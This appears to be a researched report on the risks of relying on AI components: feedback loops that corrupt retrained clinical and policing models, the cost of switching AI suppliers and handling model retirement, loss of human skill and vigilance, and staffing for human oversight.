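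If people react abruptly to the predictions, the process may never settle. When a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, everyone may take it and cause a jam. The retrained app then predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road and it empties again. The proof also requires a well-behaved error function, and a neural network's error function often isn't well behaved when written in terms of the network's internal settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on the model's predictions rather than on those settings.

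A stable model can still do harm. The bank's final prediction of 20% is exactly right, but half of those defaults happen only because of the predictions, and the bank's current data wouldn't reveal this. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model. The theory therefore can't be used to define the effect of deploying a model, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to withdraw one.

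### Loops that reduce error

Some feedback loops improve predictions. If loan applicants adjust their applications to earn a better score, a bank that retrains on the adjusted applications can get close to the best model for applicants who behave this way. Perdomo and colleagues prove this under the same condition on ε and some further assumptions about the error function.

The measured error can also shrink because people follow the model. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024), where "hidden" covers any unintended loop, cites a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. If buyers and sellers trust the predicted price, sales happen near it, and the next version learns from those sales. In the paper's mathematical model, errors can either shrink toward zero or grow without limit. An error close to zero may therefore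 mean only that people follow the predictions closely. One check is to compare the predictions with valuations by surveyors who have not seen them.

### An alert that looks worse because it works

The opposite can happen in a hospital. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help. An alert flags 60 of them, along with 140 patients who were never in danger. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and the treatment keeps 40 of the 60 from deteriorating.

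| | What the alert did | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 without treatment | 60 |
| Number of these flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorations flagged) | 60% | 33% |
| Correct alerts, out of 200 | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |

The records count the 40 rescued patients as false alarms, so the alert's measured sensitivity falls as the treatment saves more patients. It would have been 60% if the treatment had saved nobody and zero if it had saved all 60.

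Patients with certain warning signs usually recover because doctors treat them. A model retrained on these records learns only that such patients usually recover, so it stops flagging them, and some then deteriorate. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a score that settles can mislead. A patient might have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. The score could settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment than the patient needs and leaves the true risk at 30%.

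### Simulations of retrained clinical models

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a loop that makes false predictions come true. A model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, doctors switch from treatment to comfort care, and the patient dies. The death then enters the training data as a correct prediction. The simulation used records of about 31,000 patients from a Boston hospital and started each model with a false positive rate of 20%, so it wrongly flagged one survivor in five.

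When doctors always followed the predictions, the false positive rate kept rising as the model was updated. In one test the AUC, the measure used for the sepsis models, stayed stable, so a hospital tracking only AUC would have missed the problem. A model trained on the earliest two years and never updated did worse than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated on data the loop had corrupted. Retraining on only the latest year was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital records.

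Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated interventions of varying effectiveness across 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set a death-prediction model to flag 90% of the patients who died. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag, fell by between 9% and 39%. They also found the hidden loop described earlier. A death-prediction model built after the hospital had started using a kidney injury model lost between 8% and 15% of its specificity, and when both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%.

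In both studies, routine retraining can damage a model, though they simulate different mechanisms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, calls loops like Adam's "self-fulfilling" and loops that prevent the predicted outcome "self-negating". It proposes rating each model by how strongly its predictions influence the world and how serious the effects would be.

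Neither simulation shows how large these effects are in a working hospital. Adam and colleagues call theirs a worst-case analysis, and the false positive rate rose more slowly when their simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model. Vaid and colleagues note that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how well the treatment will work, and the wide range in the simulation's results reflects that uncertainty.

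Adam and colleagues also propose comparing the model's sensitivity before and after the hospital starts using it. A significant rise suggests a self-fulfilling loop. In the invented example, sensitivity falls from 60% to 33%, so a large change in either direction deserves investigation. A change in the mix of patients could produce the same result, so the comparison can give grounds for suspecting a loop but cannot show whether one exists.

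### No clean record to withdraw to

An organization that wants to withdraw a component may have no recent record of how things go without it. In the invented hospital, switching off the alert would raise deteriorations from 60 to 100. The managers see only the 60, of which the alert flagged 20, so they might reasonably conclude that the alert contributes little.

Police records can mislead in the other direction, because officers who stop visiting a neighborhood discover fewer crimes there. Recorded crime may fall after the withdrawal even if actual crime does not, making the withdrawal look more successful than it was.

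An organization should keep a copy of its records from before the component arrived, to use in place of records it may have affected. These older records go out of date, though, as Adam's model trained on the earliest two years did. A past trial may not help much either. Los Angeles had run a randomized trial of PredPol in three police divisions, but the R Street Institute reports that the city's police inspector general later found too little data to show whether the software reduced crime. The department dropped it in 2020.

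### Comparison groups, exceptions and logs

The most reliable remedy is to keep some cases away from the component. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group for whom doctors receive no score. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a score retrained on their records would underestimate the danger. Women in the holdout set would get the best care available without the score, and their records would train the next version. Women who had a score but no aspirin could not replace the holdout set, because the score influenced who went without aspirin.

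The test can harm the people in the holdout set. In the invented hospital, 10% of patients deteriorate without the alert and 6% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the hospital would need about 720 patients in each group. About 29 of the 720 without the alert would deteriorate because it was withheld.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing such a test is often less ethical than running it, because the alternatives spread a bad score's errors over everybody. The figures here support that argument, since wrongly withdrawing the alert would harm another 29 people in the next 720 admissions and more after that. Under their assumptions, the harm from a holdout set also grows more slowly than the population, so eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the harm. Patients assigned to the worse group may still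 be harmed. The case for a test is strongest when doctors don't know whether the alert helps, which is usually early on.

Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomized predictions, since two similar patients could get different answers. Rotating whole wards or districts, as Pittsburgh did with its half-zones, avoids some of that discomfort and leaves nobody permanently without the tool. But rotation also did harm, at least if the force had enough officers to patrol both halves, because there were 24 extra crimes in the hot spots that police were not told about.

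Randomized exceptions are a smaller version of the same idea. A police force could send one patrol in twenty to a randomly chosen area to get some data from places the software doesn't flag. A hospital could withhold a random share of alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. This puts fewer people at risk but doesn't show how alerts affect the patients with the highest scores.

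Logging is easier and harms nobody directly. For each case, the organization records the prediction, who saw it, what they did and what happened next. Vaid and colleagues concluded that hospitals may have to record model use to keep predictive models viable, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid urging health systems to start promptly. A team can use the log to exclude affected cases when it retrains the model. In Adam's simulation, the most effective practical remedy was to drop every patient the model had flagged from the retraining data.

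An alert's true sensitivity can't be worked out from a log alone. In the invented hospital, 180 flagged patients did not deteriorate, and the log would not show which 40 of them would have done so without treatment. The hospital could measure the sensitivity by calculating scores for the comparison group and hiding them from doctors, much as Mass General Brigham did when it ran its sepsis model silently before launch. It would also have to hide the scores from everyone else, including any undeclared consumer. If a bed manager used them to decide who gets a place in intensive care, the scores would affect the comparison group's care.

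## Measuring what it would take to leave the supplier

An organization with a faulty AI component can sometimes keep the function and change the supplier. The switch may require editing only one line of code, which makes the rest of the work easy to underestimate. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort.

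### Why suppliers discount early and charge later

A supplier can charge more once its customers would have to pay to leave. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that suppliers therefore compete hard for new customers, with introductory offers and price wars, and make the money back later.

Suppose two suppliers offer equally good models, and each spends £100,000 a year to serve a customer. Switching suppliers would cost the customer £30,000. In the second year the current supplier can charge up to £130,000, because switching to a rival that charges £100,000 would cost the customer the same in total. Both suppliers know this in the first year, so competition can push the first-year price down to £70,000. The customer then pays £200,000 over two years, the same as if switching were free.

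A customer who expected the increase has lost nothing in this example. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. But they conclude that switching costs more often weaken competition and favor established firms.

The customer may also be right to stay with a worse product. If moving costs £30,000 and the rival's model is worth £25,000 a year more at the same price, the customer loses £5,000 over one year but gains £20,000 over two. If the current supplier will probably catch up within a year, the customer should stay. Fast progress in AI can therefore keep customers with their current supplier, when no rival stays ahead long enough for them to recover the cost of moving.

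A supplier that charges existing customers more at renewal than it charges new ones is a better warning sign of a coming price increase than a low price today. A low price doesn't prove that an increase is coming. Marshall notes that Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the previous version, but cheaper computing or ordinary competition could explain that.

### What the organization would have to redo

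Most of the costs of leaving an AI supplier come from work that the organization did to fit one model.

| Switching cost | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Prompts tuned to one model | Run them on the new model, count the failures and time the repair of a sample |
| Test suites | Count the important tasks that have no tests, and time the writing of a few |
| Fine-tuned versions | Price a repeat of the training, and check that the training examples still exist |
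| Data in the supplier's cloud | Export a sample, then scale up the charges and conversion time |
| Security approval | Look up how long the last few approvals took |
| Contracts | Add up minimum payments, lost discounts and any months of paying two suppliers |
| Users' knowledge of the model's mistakes | Compare the share of errors users catch with the old model and in a trial of the new one |

The evidence on how well prompts transfer to another model is mixed. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a search product from Tursio that averages 33 language model calls per question. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names, for example, and GPT-4.5-preview sometimes replied in a format that Tursio's software couldn't read. New prompts with more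 explicit instructions raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%.

Verint, which makes customer-service software, had an easier time. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the company moved a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month off Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired. They tried rewriting the prompt for one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the old prompt.

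Two experiments also got different results when they transferred tuned prompts between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers; accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. The prompt that most helped its own model made five of the seven others worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts lowered accuracy on a language reasoning test by an average of 1.4%. An organization therefore can't know whether its prompts will transfer until it tests them. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a single question may pass through separate prompts for safety, classification, rewriting, answering and formatting, and that each needs retesting.

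Good tests are expensive to write, but the organization can use them again for the next move. Verint used another language model to grade answers. On the company's own questions, this grader approved 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If p is the true share of correct answers, then

pass rate = 0.905 × p + 0.375 × (1 − p)

By this formula, a model that passes 80% of the time is right about 80% of the time, but one that passes 85% is right about 90% of the time. The raw scores therefore understate the difference between the models by about half. Three people judged 146 answers by hand to measure such error rates, and Verint can reuse their judgments to compare other models. Casey and colleagues also calculate how uncertain each comparison is, which matters with samples this small.

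Fine-tuning, in which an organization trains a model further on its own examples, is harder to carry over to a new model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined 3,931 changes that programmers made to open-source software when a model was retired. The typical change added 6 lines of code if the application used only prompts, 63 if it used agents, 155 if it searched stored documents and 693 if it used a fine-tuned model. The figure for fine-tuned models is rough because only 62 of the changes involved them. PayPal's head of AI product told VentureBeat that the company had decided to fine-tune less, partly because it had to repeat the work for each new model.

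Applications that search documents usually store them as embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so an organization that switches models has to process every document again. The computing may be cheap, but someone also has to check that searches still find the right documents.

Security approval can rule out suppliers that look like obvious alternatives. Verint's internal review eliminated many models over bias, licensing, the location of customers' data or hosting costs, and left 11 candidates. Of the final five, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers, but it was expensive and unavailable in three of the four non-US regions that Verint compared. The company chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite where the service had to process files. It expected the new arrangement to be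 faster and cheaper, with answers at least as good. An organization that approves a second supplier before it needs one can avoid waiting for a review during an emergency.

### How a better model breaks a working system

People who work with a model learn where it goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to the hospital. It is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She may make worse decisions with the new version, even though it is more accurate overall.

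The table shows the same problem with invented figures for 1,000 cases. The old model is right in 900 of them and the new one in 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Here it is 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6%. Suppose the staff knew which 100 cases the old model got wrong and handled those themselves, so that no errors got through. If they keep the same habits with the new model, they will still catch 30 of its errors but miss the 40 new ones. The accuracy of the whole process then falls from 100% to 96%, even though the model's own accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%.

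The researchers tested this with a game in which paid workers sorted objects with advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better than before if the update added no new kinds of error. If it did, they did worse than they would have without the update until they learned the new pattern. The heavy penalty for wrong advice was meant to imitate high-stakes work, and the effect would probably be smaller where mistakes do less harm.

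Bansal and colleagues also developed a training method that penalizes a new model for getting wrong what the old one got right. This often improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. But a customer who rents a model can't use the method, because only the supplier can retrain the model.

Later work found similar problems in models working without a human partner. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava et al., 2020) showed that training on more but noisier data can make a model more accurate but less compatible with its previous version. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of OpenAI's commercial models from two different dates and found that their behavior had changed.

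In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its chance of answering correctly was at least 20 percentage points lower than the older model's and the difference was statistically significant. In the six comparisons where the newer model had the higher total score, it was reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that were fairly hard for these models, so the share may be lower on routine work.

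Some of the damage from switching models was in the format of the answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in layout. A person reading the answers might never notice the change, but a program that needs an exact format could stop working.

An organization that asks each question only once will miss many of these changes. Across all the comparisons, answers to 202 questions became reliably worse. Comparing one randomly chosen answer from each model showed a change from right to wrong on only 87 of those questions. Single answers showed 175 such changes in total, but half weren't reliable declines. The most important questions are therefore worth asking many times, starting with the ones the current system gets right.

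In VentureBeat's survey, 55% of respondents whose companies swapped models said the new one did at least as well. The other 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. VentureBeat didn't ask whether the new models were meant to be better or just cheaper, so the survey can't show how often a model chosen as an upgrade performs worse.

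### The case that lock-in is weakening

The most quoted evidence that customers are free to change suppliers comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports that 81% of large companies use three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. An outside research vendor surveyed 100 senior executives for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. The firm discloses the investment, and says that the respondents were not a random sample and that their companies may be ahead of others in adopting AI.

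The 81% also includes companies that were only testing some of the models, but Messer's Fortune column *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) presents the same figures as the share of companies "running" three or more model families. Even if the respondents had been chosen at random, a rise from 68% to 81% would only just be statistically significant with samples of 100. Wang and colleagues themselves say that switching costs are rising.

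Using several suppliers doesn't necessarily make any of them easier to replace. a16z (2025) found that companies bought from several suppliers mainly because different models were better at different jobs, and avoiding lock-in was a lesser reason. A company that uses one model for programming and another for customer service depends on both. An assessor should ask whether a second model has done the same task on real cases, and how recently.

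Two models may also fail together because they run in the same cloud. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 68% of organizations used Google Cloud or Google's Gemini models. Some of them could lose access to several companies' models in one Google outage.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. Both will be wrong in only 1% of cases if their errors are unrelated, but if they fail on the same cases, that rises to 10% and the second model adds no protection. Hydari and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models creates single points of failure. An organization can check for shared errors by running both models on cases with known answers and counting the ones that both get wrong.

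Similar interfaces make moving easier. *MigrateLib* (2025) describes OpenAI's request format as a standard that most models accept. A gateway like the one described earlier also helps, although the company still has to retest the application. But a company that uses a supplier's special features can become locked in again. Messer compares this with Oracle's databases. Customers could move standard database commands elsewhere, but many had also written decades of business rules in PL/SQL, a language that only Oracle's databases could run. Similarly, when OpenAI shut down its Assistants API in August 2026, customers who had built agents with it had to rewrite code instead of just changing a model's name.

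AI can now do part of the work of switching suppliers. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that customers can negotiate harder because AI does the tedious work of migration. That is plausible for code, since 43% of the changes in Kim's wider sample included a credit to an AI coding assistant. But *What a diff makes* (2025), which tested AI on code migration, found it a useful starting point that still needed thorough review. AI also doesn't shorten a security review or a contract's notice period.

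Customers' behaviour when a supplier retires a model is better evidence than executives' statements about their options. Customers have to test a replacement anyway, so this is the cheapest time to leave. If moving to the same supplier's next model costs £20,000 and moving to a rival costs £30,000, leaving adds only £10,000. Yet Kim found that among open-source changes that named a new model, only 8% moved to another supplier, while another 16% added a second supplier. The 8% doesn't measure lock-in directly, because many customers may have liked their supplier's new model, but it does show that customers who can switch easily rarely do so.

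Verint left its supplier, and other organizations can do the same if they have good tests and approved alternatives. The largest technology companies can also use their own models, which few of their customers could afford to develop. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, reports that both companies, which develop their own models, are trying to rely less on outside AI.

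### Version pinning and notice of retirement

Many suppliers let a customer pin a version, which means staying on one dated release while newer ones come out. Pinning prevents unexpected changes, but it keeps the old version's faults, including any the supplier has since fixed for safety reasons. It also lasts only until the supplier retires that version, which AI Assurance puts at 12 to 18 months after general release. Casey and colleagues say they have to migrate for this reason roughly every 12 months. An organization should therefore budget for switching as a regular expense.

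According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. In VentureBeat's survey, 36% of swaps took more than a month of extra engineering. If security approval takes another month, Anthropic's 60-day minimum is barely enough time to switch.

Many projects don't migrate within the notice period. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the model's shutdown date. Some of those applications may no longer have been in use, and of the late changes that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, only 40% were clearly repairs to a working product. Open-source projects are also probably less careful than companies with paying customers. Still, longer notice seemed to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year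 notice for the Assistants API. Part of that gap may be because leaving the Assistants API required a rewrite, which people tend to plan for.

Preparation and experience did not make projects much more punctual. Projects that already used a gateway or similar layer were late 70% of the time, compared with 72% for those without one. Projects that went through several retirements were late just as often in the later ones, although they made the repair sooner. Some developers learned of a retirement only from an error message, and others got no error message. For example, one application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. An automatic check of each model's name against the supplier's retirement list would have caught most of these cases.

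An organization that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained settings anyone can download, can keep using it after the supplier retires it. But 27% of the organizations that answered VentureBeat's question couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, so they may not know which ones they could keep.

### Legal rights to leave

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically unfeasible. It may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that, even for transferring the data. It can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

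Customers who leave have a right to take their own data, but not the provider's trade secrets. A company could probably take its stored conversations and training examples, but not a fine-tuned version of a proprietary model. Some custom-built services are exempt from parts of the law, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed wider exemptions. An assessor should therefore check the current text to see which rules apply to the type of service and the date of the contract.

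Financial firms have stricter duties. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. They must document and test the plans and identify alternatives. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects plans for both an orderly exit and a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's sudden failure.

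Organizations in other industries can hold themselves to the same standard. One useful test is to run a week's real cases through the alternative supplier's model and record how many fail and how long the repairs take. But people will have to do the work if a regulator restricts the use of AI for the task or if every available model makes the same dangerous mistake, because switching suppliers won't help in either case.

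## Checking whether people could still do the work

When no model is fit or permitted to do a task, an organization has to rely on its own people. They may have lost the skill through lack of practice, or too many of them may have left. They may also have stopped checking the component's output, so nobody will notice when it fails. An organization can restore skill through practice and capacity through hiring, but to restore vigilance it has to change how people check. An assessor should therefore test for each loss separately.

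### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are often poorly prepared to take over from a machine. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. In an automated plant, operators mostly watch, and they take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. By then they may be badly out of practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly in a few moves, but one who has only watched for years may overshoot and make it oscillate around the target.

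Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. People also develop it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Office work can usually wait while someone thinks, so having to take over suddenly is less of a problem there than in a power station, but the argument about practice still applies. Operators get plenty of experience when alarms are frequent, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. An AI component that fails every day keeps people in practice, and their ability to do the work without it may weaken as it improves.

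### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether doctors used the software. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

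The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The doctors were also much busier in the second period. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that fatigue or lack of time could explain the decline. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits.

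The patients may have differed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more people from the waiting list. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

With the AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the AI made up for about half of the loss, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) and other correspondents.

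A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of colonoscopies before AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% afterward. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

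Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, fits this explanation less well. It also found no decline in detection without AI, over three years at a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms.

Neither study rules out some loss of skill. Doctors tend to improve with experience, which could hide a decline over such long periods. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. A hospital therefore has good reason to measure how its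 own doctors perform without AI, but little basis for assuming they have become worse.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomized experiments are better at showing cause and effect, though most test whether people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an old one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, but they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

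Results varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it do all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who let it write the code and then made sure they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. But Shen and Tamkin divided 26 people among six patterns of use, so each group was very small, and the participants chose their own approach.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people performed after losing AI without warning, much as they would in an outage. In the second experiment, which had a final sample of 585, people worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes and did the last three unaided. People who had previously had AI solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for the control group. The loss was concentrated among those who had mainly asked the AI for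 answers, who solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, at 76%. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, but its exclusion rules probably removed more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group.

Students may also remember less of what they produce with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 65% of students who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code two days later, compared with 45% of those who had used AI. On one of the tasks, the AI users had spent about half as long, so some of the difference may come from spending less time with the code.

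Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that practicing with an AI tool can improve people's skill at writing cover letters, although non-experts predicted that people would learn less with the tool than without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch a wound in a kidney with a surgical robot while AI showed them an expert's movements. They still did better than the control group when they worked without the guidance.

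In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews research on how using AI affects people's unaided ability and finds effects ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. In one trial with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. Fan concludes that none of the evidence supports a claim about the whole population.

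For an organization, the clearest risk is that new recruits never learn to do the work without AI. Average unaided performance could hold up for years while experienced employees remain, then fall as they retire. Output produced with AI won't show this decline. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people consistently did better with AI than they did once it was removed.

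### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A person can have this bias and still be able to do the work. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias from skill reallocation, in which people practice a task less because a tool does it reliably and give more attention to something else. A doctor might spend less time scanning each image for polyps and more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. The researchers consider this reallocation safe only if the hospital preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

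People can't watch closely for rare faults for long. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an employee can tick a box to confirm that they reviewed an AI draft without paying attention to what it says.

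People may also agree with a machine to protect themselves. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky. Skipping checks also saves time, which gives reviewers another reason to approve the AI's output.

*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that, across 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital, the benefit of AI disappeared during the day. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% throughout. Weariness of the alerts is a more likely explanation than tiredness alone, which should have lowered the rate without AI too.

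An organization can test vigilance by planting known errors in the component's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Someone has to remove any missed errors before they do harm. The test needs a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planting all 20 in one day would make reviewers unusually alert, so it is better to spread them over several months and tell staff that some errors are planted. Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's failure rate artificially because operators would stop trusting it.

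### When too few people remain

Even skilled and attentive employees can't review everything if there are too few of them. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back to people. The agents would have minimal privileges and would run without a person only where the agency had strong risk management and had analyzed its networks.

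*USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (Clayton, 2025) reports that the USDA had lost 20,306 of its 110,384 employees, or 18%, by mid-June 2025. The department now has fewer people to supervise any AI it adopts or to take the work back, although AI taking over the work was not the reason for the cuts.

Officials from other agencies at the same event had different views. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favored keeping humans in the loop, and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Bill Watkins said the National Nuclear Security Administration used only specific models and monitored them continuously. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health, which tolerates more risk because it does research, wanted controls on data, policy and spending before use spread further. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said her staff often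 could not support all the AI experiments people proposed. The library therefore limits its experiments when staff are short, whereas Rojas would reduce human involvement.

### Companies that reversed staff cuts

Some companies have cut staff for AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI customer-service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. About fifteen months later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again while keeping the assistant.

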